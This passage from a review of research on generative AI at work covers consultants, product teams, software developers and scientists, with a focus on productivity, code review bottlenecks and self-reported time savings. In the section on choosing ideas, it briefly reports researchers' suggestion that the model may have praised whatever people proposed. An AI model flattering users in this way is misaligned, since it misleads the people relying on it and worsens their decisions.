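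How a firm introduces AI may also affect its best work. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) cites a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap Inc. that varied how people used AI. When the firm presented AI as a thought partner, the gains were concentrated among the higher-quality results.

### Specialists and newcomers to product work

When people worked alone without AI, commercial staff tended to propose marketing ideas and R&D staff technical ones. With AI this difference disappeared. Proposals from pairs without AI clustered at either the technical or the commercial end, probably because one partner dominated, whereas those from pairs with AI were spread more evenly between the two. More technical proposals did not score better or worse than commercial ones, so moving away from their own speciality did not lower the quality of people's proposals.

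This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that AI can take over part of a specialist's role. A marketer with GPT-4 could write a concept that sounded technically balanced without an R&D colleague. But nobody had to make the product. At the stain firm, a marketer could use AI to describe a dye that fades within the hour, but the firm would still need a chemist to find one. Having marketers write such concepts may even create more laboratory work for chemists.

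The researchers also compared people who develop products regularly with people from the same business units who do so less often. Among the less experienced, working in a pair without AI brought almost no gain (0.02), while working alone with AI brought a gain of 0.32. Pairs without AI that had at least one experienced member gained about as much (0.31), so AI helped less experienced people about as much as an experienced colleague would have. Experienced people who worked alone with AI also gained (0.43). Experienced developers might therefore spend less time guiding others and get more done in their own working time. The groups are small, however, and the estimate for inexperienced pairs is particularly uncertain.

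### Choosing among five ideas

Pairs without AI picked their own highest-scoring idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI and 20% for a random choice among five. With 115 pairs without AI and 281 AI-assisted entries, the 13-point gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce. AI users still ended up with better ideas because all five of their ideas were better. The difference between their best and worst ideas was about the same as in the other groups.

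The experiment does not show why AI users chose less well, and some may not have consulted the AI about the choice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the model may have praised whatever people proposed, whereas a human partner would sometimes have objected. People may also know an idea less thoroughly when a model helped to write it. Evaluators in the health-contest experiment tended to follow an AI's written reasons, and the same tendency here would also lead to worse choices. A human partner seems to have helped more with choosing ideas than with thinking of them. The average scores don't show this because each combines the two stages.

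People who used AI were also 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth, although their proposals were better. An idea inside a company needs someone to argue for it, so this lower confidence could matter later. In an experiment at the clothing retailer H&M, employees who began developing an idea before turning to AI felt more ownership of it (Nordqvist, 2026, *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership*). The researchers did not track whether the ideas went further.

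### One day, one company, one model

The Procter & Gamble workshop differed from ordinary work in ways that could understate the value of either AI or a human partner. The participants had little practice with AI and the tool was not built for groups, so skilled users might gain more. The limit of five ideas per entry also removed one of AI's main advantages, its ability to produce many ideas. But pairs of strangers on a one-day call probably underperform teams that have worked together for years, because long-standing teammates know who knows what and can disagree without offence. If so, the experiment underestimates the value of a partner and makes people look easier to replace than they are.

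People who used AI reported more excitement and less anxiety than those who worked alone without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that AI can give some of the social benefit of a teammate. But people reported these feelings on a single day, about a tool that was part of a company training programme, and the day itself may have affected their moods. Less friction can also be a bad sign, since disagreement sometimes leads to better ideas.

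The experiment used models from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Better models would probably raise individuals' scores, but their effect on the value of a partner is hard to predict. The experiment also had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can show that a second person added little once AI was available, but not how much the first person added. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposal, though others kept none.

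Nobody has reported whether any of the products reached a shop or made money. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that a slightly better chance of a major product could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company, but they assume that the experts' scores predict success in the market. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the Harvard institute behind the research, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant to the company. The researchers say they kept full independence, and they registered their main analyses before collecting the data.

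### A shoe and a business case

A year earlier, Boston Consulting Group had run an experiment with 758 of its consultants, which *Organization Science* published in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Each consultant first did a task without AI to establish a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short course on writing prompts.

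Half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market or sport and take it from concept to launch. The 18 tasks included listing ten ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. An executive at a large footwear company said that the tasks almost exactly matched the company's own process. The consultants' answers scored an average of 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with both GPT-4 and the course. Those with AI also reached the last task 22 to 28% sooner.

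The original graders were business students, who might be easy to impress, so the researchers had design students with footwear experience grade the work again. By the design students' grades, AI improved the creativity of individual shoe ideas by only 12 to 14%, compared with a 30 to 34% gain in overall quality in the original grading. Across all 18 tasks, though, the design students found a slightly larger gain than the business students had. AI thus seems to have helped less with the idea for the shoe than with all the writing a company has to do for it.

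Consultants who had done worse on the baseline task gained the most from AI, but the better half also gained a lot. If AI narrows skill gaps in this way, a firm has less reason to pay extra for its strongest people on such tasks.

The other half of the consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews with company insiders containing details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without substantial help from a person. Consultants without AI were right 84% of the time, compared with 71% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also taken the prompting course. The last group also spent the least time on the case. Graders who did not know the right answer found recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive,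 even when the recommendations were wrong.

This result is an exception to the pattern in the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, where adding AI tended to help if people were better at the task than the AI. The consultants were better than GPT-4 at this task, but access to it still made them worse. They could ignore its answer, but many did not.

The researchers looked for a case that GPT-4 would fail, so the 19-point average drop does not show how often AI misleads consultants. The April 2023 version of GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might well notice what the interviews reveal about the figures. The lasting lesson is that the consultants could not tell that the model would get a familiar kind of problem wrong. A product team may do work that AI helps with and work that it gets wrong in the same week. It might save hours on the press release for a shoe but choose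 the wrong shoe to launch, and its managers would find the argument for that choice more convincing than they would have without AI.

The two halves of the experiment have different implications for staffing. With AI, consultants could produce the launch material in fewer hours, so the firm would need fewer people unless it took on more projects. In the business case, the consultants' own judgement was worth more than the tool, and the firm would have lost money by relying less on that judgement.

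### Data science by people who are not data scientists

Boston Consulting Group ran another trial in March and April 2024, this time on work that its consultants did not know how to do. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave them data science problems that would normally go to a specialist (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*). More than 60% of the participants had never written code or knew only the basics. The invitation went to all of the firm's consultants, and of the 986 who signed up, 573 began and 487 finished. The researchers randomly assigned half of the 986 to receive ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and training in how to use it. They assigned the rest to receive training in web resources for programmers, such as the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

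Each consultant did two of three 90-minute tasks. The tasks were to write code that cleaned and combined two sets of customer data, to find mistakes in a statistical analysis and interpret its charts, and to predict the results of international football matches. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong if a person simply passed them on to it. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

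The table shows how many points below the average data scientist each group scored. The scores come from an earlier version of the study, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 78% |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 63% |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 40% |

ChatGPT helped most with coding, where the instructions set out what a clean dataset should look like. It helped least with prediction, where people had to choose a method themselves. Consultants who could already code came within about five points of the data scientists on coding and statistics, but were 20 points behind on prediction. The earlier version of the study concluded that consultants with ChatGPT matched data scientists on coding, but the current version rejects the idea that they did as well as experts.

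ChatGPT assisted the consultants, who could do work that had been out of reach, and partly replaced the data scientists, since the firm would otherwise have put one of them on the job. The consultants resemble the generalists in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model, who can compete for the specialist's work once a machine does the hard part. However, the data scientists worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether a consultant or a data scientist would be the better choice if the firm gave ChatGPT to both.

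The business case and the data science tasks were both designed so that GPT-4 would fail, yet AI hurt people on the first and helped them on the second. The most likely reason is that most consultants could solve the business case unaided, so a wrong answer from GPT-4 could only lead them away from the right one, whereas few could write the code, so even a flawed draft gave them somewhere to start. This suggests that firms will gain more from giving AI to people working outside their speciality than experiments on familiar work imply, as long as flawed drafts can be corrected.

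Dropouts are a reason for some caution, since over 400 people who signed up never began, and more people in the ChatGPT group than in the other group handed in the coding task. Wiles and colleagues checked that such dropouts could not explain the main results. Several of the researchers worked for Boston Consulting Group and one for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and helped design the tasks.

### After the tool is gone

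After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, on topics such as how to handle missing data or the chance of flipping three heads in a row. Those who had used ChatGPT did no better than those who had not. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a frame that lets its wearer lift heavy things but leaves them no stronger when they take it off.

The trial measured whether consultants gained new knowledge and found no sign that they did. It did not test whether they lost skills they already had. Consultants who used ChatGPT did no worse on the five questions than those who did the same tasks with ordinary websites, so the trial gives no evidence that ChatGPT hindered learning either. Five questions at the end of a single session are a coarse test, and people usually learn technical skills through repeated practice. *When AI performs, what remains?*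 summarises a randomised essay-writing experiment with 117 students that also tested participants at the end of the session. To find out whether professionals lose skills they stop using, researchers would have to follow them for months or years.

If consultants learn nothing lasting from doing data science with ChatGPT, a firm can't expect them to become data scientists by doing more of it. The firm needs to keep some specialists to check the work, as Wiles and colleagues recommend, and find another way to train new ones. De Freitas and colleagues raised the same concern about junior staff who no longer do the work their seniors learned from. A firm may employ fewer data scientists and depend more heavily on each of them. None of the three trials measured changes in staffing, which would take experiments on whole firms.

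A firm that expects ChatGPT to remain available has more reason to worry about its consultants' judgement of the tool than about whether they can filter a dataset by hand. Before and after the tasks, the researchers asked participants how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. The consultants who used ChatGPT and those who did not started out with similar answers. Afterwards, those who had used it gave it a 5 to 10 percentage point higher chance than the others did on each of the four problems that it could not solve. People who were overconfident in ChatGPT from the start still gained a lot from using it, so their misplaced trust did little harm in these tasks. The business case shows that such trust can do harm when the tool's answer is wrong and the person could have found the right one alone.

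## Software development: records of tools in use

The company trials lasted a day or less, too short to show whether a firm ends up with more products or fewer employees. Researchers can look for both in software, because programmers' ordinary tools keep a dated record of much of their work. Generative AI has also gone further in software than in other kinds of development work, so if it replaces developers, the signs should appear here early.

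### What the records contain

Programmers keep their code in a version-control system, which saves each change, called a commit, with its author and date. When a piece of work is ready, its author bundles the commits into a pull request, a request for colleagues to accept them into the shared product. In code review, a colleague reads the change and approves it, rejects it or asks for revisions. After approval, the author merges the change, and the team later releases a new version to users. Many firms also plan their work in a tracker such as Jira, where an "issue" is one piece of work and an "epic" is a whole feature or project.

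Records from software tools let a researcher follow a gain from the first line of code to the finished product. Doing the same for the chemists at the stain firm would require timing their work in the laboratory. But AI can inflate counts of code without a real gain, because it tends to write longer code for the same function. The records also capture little of the conversations about design.

### More code, little more output

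Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, and combine staff lists, code changes, Jira issues, calendars and logs of three AI tools.

Because the firms adopted the tools at different times, Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in a firm after adoption with the change over the same months in firms that had not adopted yet. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the adoption date depends on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which has little to do with a firm's growth. That is plausible for firms that adopted a few months apart, but less so for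 firms that never adopted.

They separated assistants, which suggest code while a person works, from AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

| Change after the firm adopts | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three effects of agents are statistically clear, but the only clear effect of assistants is on commits. These effects are averages over whole firms, including engineers who never opened the tool, so the effects on users are probably larger.

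Firms finished slightly more issues and epics after adoption, but the increases could be due to chance, and for agents the data rule out a gain above 12%. If pull requests rise by 23% and finished work by at most 12%, no more than about half of the task-level gain carries through to the firm. Chen and Stratton also checked whether issues had become bigger, which would hide some of the gain. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no sign that the average issue had grown.

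Another weakness of counting issues is that the count depends on how many issues someone plans. If a product manager still plans twelve issues a month, faster engineers will still finish twelve. In its summary of an earlier version of the research, Jellyfish lists requirements and design decisions among the likely limits. It also lists caution, since many firms use AI on bug backlogs and not on their most important features.

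Employment did not change detectably either. For agents, the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total headcount and of more than 13.8% in its engineering staff. The first bound is tight, but the second would allow a firm with 200 engineers to have lost 27 of them. Agents were also new when the data ended. Demand for programmers in general has held up so far. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, adverts for software developers have grown faster over the past year than adverts for other occupations.

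### From a line of code to a release

The gain in output from AI tools shrinks at each stage between writing code and getting it to users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with someone who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were using AI privately. The table shows developers' output after they adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone.

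| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These gains are far larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because they are for individual adopters and partly because public GitHub includes hobby projects, where large amounts of untidy code are more acceptable. Demirer and colleagues also matched on earlier activity, but people may adopt an agent just when they are about to start something big, and matching can't fully remove that bias. The shape of the decline is more reliable than any single estimate.

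Demirer and colleagues estimate from this decline an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. With that elasticity and equal weights in the constant-elasticity formula, doubling the code that reaches the next stage raises output by 21% if human effort there stays the same, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole American economy. But it depends on attributing the whole decline to a shortage of human effort, and some of the extra code was probably never meant for release.

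### How review becomes the bottleneck

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year, and put no limit on their AI budgets. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

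The number of pull requests at the firm grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The median request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. AI-written requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

Code is harder to review when its author hasn't read it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare with the time before AI, 49% said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. For oversized changes, 60% said more often and 13% said less often. Only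 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it, and those frustrated with reviewing may have been more likely to reply.

Suppose a team submits 40 pull requests a week, each takes an hour to review, and the team has 44 hours a week for reviewing (the numbers are invented). If AI raises submissions by 23%, to 49, the team can review only 44 of them, and the backlog grows by five a week. If each review also takes 10% longer, because the changes are bigger or nobody can explain why they were made, the team can review only 40. It then ships the same number of changes as before, despite writing 23% more.

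Reviewers under this pressure start to skim. At the firm with the doubling target, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed near half. An interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Evidence is mixed on how reviewers spend the extra time. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. At the firm with the target, AI-written requests drew more comments but no more rounds, which suggests that reviewers spent the extra time understanding the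 code rather than getting it fixed.

Although the same engineers write and review code, several things make it hard for a firm to clear the queue by having them write less and review more. Only some engineers know a given part of the code well enough to judge a change to it. Managers often reward merged requests, and an interviewee in Newman and colleagues' research mentioned a quota of three a week. Reviewing is also tiring, and 56% of the developers surveyed found it more draining than before AI, while 24% did not.

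### What developers do with their time

A person's tasks can change a great deal while headcount stays the same. The best evidence on this task reallocation for early tools comes from *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), which uses weekly data on 187,489 developers over two years. When GitHub launched its AI coding tool, Copilot, in June 2022, it gave free access to the leading maintainers of open-source projects, chosen by an internal ranking with a cut-off. Developers just on either side of the cut-off are nearly alike, so later differences between them probably come from the free access (a regression discontinuity design).

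Maintainers with free access shifted towards coding and away from project management (answering other people's questions, sorting requests and discussing plans). As a percentage of all their activity, coding rose by 5.4% and project management fell by 10%, according to *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), a brief on the research from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. They also worked alone more and tried more unfamiliar projects and programming languages. Less able developers shifted more. GitHub paid for part of the research, and two of the five researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

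These are shares of recorded actions, which can differ from shares of time. Hoffmann and colleagues model a developer who divides a fixed amount of effort between coding and managing, with AI reducing the effort that coding takes. Suppose the developer has ten hours, values both equally, and at first completes five coding and five management tasks at an hour each. AI then halves the time a coding task takes. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2, management falls to 3.3 tasks and coding takes 6.7 hours. If it is 0.5, management rises to 5.9 tasks and coding takes only 4.1 hours, yet coding's share of completed tasks still rises from 50% to 59%. An activity log alone would show a shift towards coding in both cases.

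Other evidence suggests that developers did spend less time coding. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 56.5% of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had reduced their coding time, and 14.5% said it had increased. Yet the number of characters typed each month grew much faster among AI users than among non-users.

With the first wave of AI assistants, engineers finished coding tasks faster, and their managers gave them slightly more coding rather than moving them into planning and strategy. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, classified about 17 million Jira issues at 500 firms. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's tasks were of the kind AI could help with, mostly coding that needs little knowledge of the company. After firms adopted assistants, that share rose by one percentage point.

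Agents seem to be changing the job more. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviewing had moved towards questions of design and intent, and 14% disagreed. The typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. Some had begun to manage software as well as people, and 14% of those who described their use of AI for review had one agent assign work to others. ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development* reports a survey that found 81% of developers now spend more time reviewing code. The survey was done for Harness, which sells software-delivery tools and so has an interest in the result.

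AI has made people who can judge whether a code change makes sense more valuable to the firms that need them, but those firms may be getting worse at training new ones. In the same survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% said that reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the code's author, while 19% disagreed. One reviewer, whose comments went straight into the author's AI tool, said "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs".

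### Trials that point in opposite directions

Most of these records describe people and firms that chose to use AI. Randomised trials remove that choice, and their results have ranged from a large gain to a loss.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three field experiments covering 4,867 developers. Microsoft gave Copilot to some developers before others in 2022, and Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer did the same in 2023. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most. The results varied by company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) puts the rise in weekly pull requests at 13 to 22% for Microsoft and 8 to 9% for Accenture.

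The nonprofit METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, found the opposite in a trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed their upcoming tasks on open-source projects they already knew, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, although the developers had expected AI to speed them up. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them.

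METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original group now took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but both margins of error include zero. METR calls the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choice. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided entering tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

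If developers hold back even a few such tasks, the trial can miss most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine four-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. AI saves about 35% of the time across all ten, but if the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low, though it can't say by how much.

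Cui and colleagues counted finished tasks, while METR timed them, which explains part of their disagreement. Developers who split their work into smaller pieces would complete more tasks without saving any time.

The gain from AI also depends on the code. At the firm with the doubling target, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in code collections begun since 2022, but by only 12%, which could be due to chance, in older ones. Newman and colleagues' interviewees gave a reason: old code mixes outdated and current conventions, and the AI can't tell which to copy. METR's developers already knew their projects' conventions, so the tool could help them less and had more chances to make mistakes. The Boston Consulting Group trials showed a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar work. He, Agarwal and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the gain at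 the firm with the target. The conflicting findings on experience make sense if the experience that reduces the gain is familiarity with a particular body of code.

The effects of practice and of better tools are hard to separate. In Demirer and colleagues' data, each generation of tools added to the gains. At the firm with the target, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and reached roughly 1.5 times the earlier level as use accumulated. A trial of a few weeks would have measured only the initial 12%. AI users' lead over their colleagues did not grow after any new model came out, but by then so few colleagues worked without AI that the comparison is weak.

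### Whether machines take over the reviewing

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that firms should stop using human reviewers. It contends that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply, that people reading changes on a screen are badly placed to catch the errors AI makes, and that a firm that keeps human approval will lose the speed it gains from using agents. Some companies already work without human review. StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that people must not review the code. But the security organisation OWASP and the Debian software project require human review of every change.

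An earlier study, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), examined 3,109 pull requests and found that 45% of those with only AI reviews were merged, against 68% of those with only human reviews. Human reviewers may have skipped changes that had little chance of being merged, leaving them with only AI reviews, so the gap doesn't prove that AI reviews were worse.

Later evidence comes from firms that use AI in code review. Newman and colleagues found that 82% of their respondents had used AI to review code, and most of those said it made their reviews better and faster. But users found it no easier than non-users to keep up with the volume of reviews, and if anything slightly harder, perhaps because people with the longest queues are the first to try AI. Of those who got AI comments on a change, 89% checked whether the comments were valid, which also takes time.

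At the firm with the doubling target, automatic reviews spread from 19% of pull requests to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Late in the period, the firm also let AI approve some changes without a person. The firm handled the extra work, but its more thorough human reviews never regained their earlier speed. After engineers at the software company Assembled adopted agents, the typical wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16, so the company built an AI reviewer that approves low-risk changes without a person (Wang, 2026, *Code review bottlenecks*). Wang, the company's technology chief, calls the early results promising.

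These cases differ in whether AI augments or automates review. When AI helps a reviewer, a person still reads every change, and the queue remains. The queue shrinks when the firm stops requiring human review. On this evidence, the bottleneck in routine review is already easing, and some of the human work that AI's extra code created will be temporary.

Whether quality suffered is less clear. At the firm with the target, the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. Those measures catch mistakes that show up within days or weeks, but they would miss code that works today and that nobody understands next year. An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, in which case its approval provides less assurance than a colleague's would.

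Some teams have deliberately slowed AI's output. Tondapu (2026), in *What AI-assisted engineering taught us about team design*, describes a model that wrote in 15 minutes what a developer might need a couple of days to understand. He recommends asking AI for a few functions at a time so that a colleague can review each one. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer first recommends smaller teams. A firm can then retrain or hire people for the late stages of development, or keep all its developers and run more projects.

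Firms that cleared the review queue would run into another limit. According to the publisher O'Reilly, an engineering director for Anthropic's coding tool said in a June 2026 talk that checking and security, along with review, now hold up her team. Finding users is a further limit. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any, and a growing share get almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Firms would need better judgement about what to build in the first case and better marketing in the second, and faster code review would help with neither.

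## Usage logs and surveys of researchers and firms

Chemists and market researchers leave less complete records of their work than programmers do, so studies of how they use AI have to rely on chatbot logs or surveys. Three AI companies published such studies about scientists in autumn 2026, and governments have surveyed firms on related questions.

### Seven hours a week

Google, its laboratory Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech ran the broadest of these studies. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined about 15 million anonymised exchanges with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists. The exchanges cover every kind of use, so the researchers discarded private and educational use and kept only the occupations where research is concentrated. Many people in those occupations don't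 do science, so another classifier picked out exchanges that met the OECD's definition of research. According to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), data analysis and modelling made up 42% of the Gemini use and research communication 14%.

Nearly half of the surveyed scientists use AI every day. On average they reported saving just under seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, a scientist who reinvests all seven hours gets about a fifth more done. An employer could instead get the original amount of work done in about a sixth fewer hours. The scientists mostly chose to do more research, but in a firm the person who controls the research budget also influences that choice.

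The extra research still has to be tested in the laboratory. About 44% of the scientists surveyed said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown (Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). This is consistent with the bottleneck models and suggests more work for people who run experiments, if the experiments are funded. But backlogs also grow without AI wherever people think of experiments faster than they can do them. A comparison with scientists who don't use AI would help separate the two explanations, but only about 7% of the sample, or 46 people, use it rarely or never.

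Checking the AI's output uses up some of the saved time. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours are counted before subtracting checking time, losing a quarter of them leaves a little over five. The effort of checking also differs by field. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist has to make a protein and try it in a living system to test a prediction about it.

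Scientists also reported shifting towards safer questions. That fits the experiments in which ideas from language models resembled one another, though a scientist with a long backlog might choose safer questions even without AI.

Not all of this AI is generative. The scientists used specialised models, such as those that predict the shape of a protein, about as much as they used coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that language models and specialised models complement each other, since language models do general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models do prediction, simulation and classification within a field. The seven hours are therefore a saving from AI in general, not from chatbots alone.

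Google recruited its scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. A June 2024 survey that no AI company ran offers a rough comparison. The Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, two large German research organisations, invited all their employees to take part, and 6,215 researchers completed it. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2025) reports that about 26% of them used AI at least daily and 22% never used it for work. AI tools improved in the two years between the surveys, which could explain much of the gap from Google's figures, so it is hard to say how much comes from recruitment.

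The German survey also tested how well researchers could write prompts, which most surveys don't. Researchers saw a picture of a visual phenomenon and were asked to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it. Only 21% wrote one that produced the correct answer at least once in ten runs, though those with training did much better. Many researchers in 2024 were probably getting less out of AI than they could have. Current models may handle poorly written prompts better.

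### Who has the idea

In OpenAI's study, *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) looked more closely at how people and AI divide the work. They analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who had free access to ChatGPT through a programme for academics. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, one as a paid contractor. Academics mostly choose their own questions and don't have to persuade a product committee, so these scientists are at best a rough guide to how scientists work in a firm's laboratory.

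Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Ideation was a much smaller use, at 7% of research requests to ChatGPT in June and July 2026, according to OpenAI figures cited in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*. But OpenAI's summary of *Science at the Frontier* leads with the finding that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Both figures can be true because the 68% includes any scientist who sent at least three messages about ideas, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

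The three-message threshold is also low because some messages could be mislabelled. To protect privacy, OpenAI had software sort the messages, and nobody read them. The average scientist sent about 320, so if the software wrongly labelled 1% of them as being about ideas, that scientist would reach the threshold without asking for an idea. The 68% figure is therefore weak. The split within the messages about ideas, as 智东西 reports it, is more informative.

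| What the scientist asked ChatGPT to do | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Refine an idea the scientist already had | 36% |
| Help with a specific question the scientist supplied | 35% |
| Propose research questions | 23% |
| Unclear | 6% |

The person therefore brought the starting point in about 71% of these messages. Liao and colleagues found that who brings it depends on the stage of the research. Scientists who were still exploring a direction often asked the AI what to investigate, but once they were developing a particular question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or criticize it.

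On this evidence, AI mostly assists academics with ideas and sometimes originates them. However, the classification treats each message separately, so an idea that a scientist pastes in for refinement may have come from a chatbot earlier. The table also doesn't show which ideas researchers kept. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s coverage, reports that Liao calls this an open question, including how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers.

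Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or change its output after about a third of requests on average. The share was highest, at 38%, in writing and communication. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed more scientific expertise. This could mean that expertise makes people better critics of the AI, or that the AI does worse on hard requests.

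The other two-thirds of requests are harder to interpret. Suppose a chemist at the stain firm asks ChatGPT for a way to make a dye fade faster. She might test the recipe at the bench, check it against a handbook, paste it into a report unread, or reject it. The log would look the same in all four cases, but only pasting it unread would be replacement. The accompanying survey suggests that much of the checking isn't logged, since the most common difficulty, listed by 45% of respondents, was the time needed to check and correct output.

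Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) is a third company study, covering 207,000 research sessions with the company's own model. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the study's main result is that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they call hardest. If that is right, the logs mainly reflect what the models could do at the time, and the small share of use for ideation is a poor predictor of its share in a few years.

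### Hours that people think they save

OpenAI also asked 251 of its scientists how long their work would have taken without AI, at the same quality. On average, they said 1.9 times as long. The ratio was highest for research software (2.83), about 2 for ideation, and lowest for research administration (1.35). Google's figure is in hours, but it is compatible with OpenAI's ratio, since someone who works with AI for about eight hours a week on tasks that would otherwise take 15 saves seven.

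Two sets of estimates can agree and still be wrong, because both could share the same bias. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) notes that OpenAI made no comparison with people who worked without AI. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. In 许's account, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville likewise objects to the OpenAI figures because people are bad at judging their own productivity, and AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

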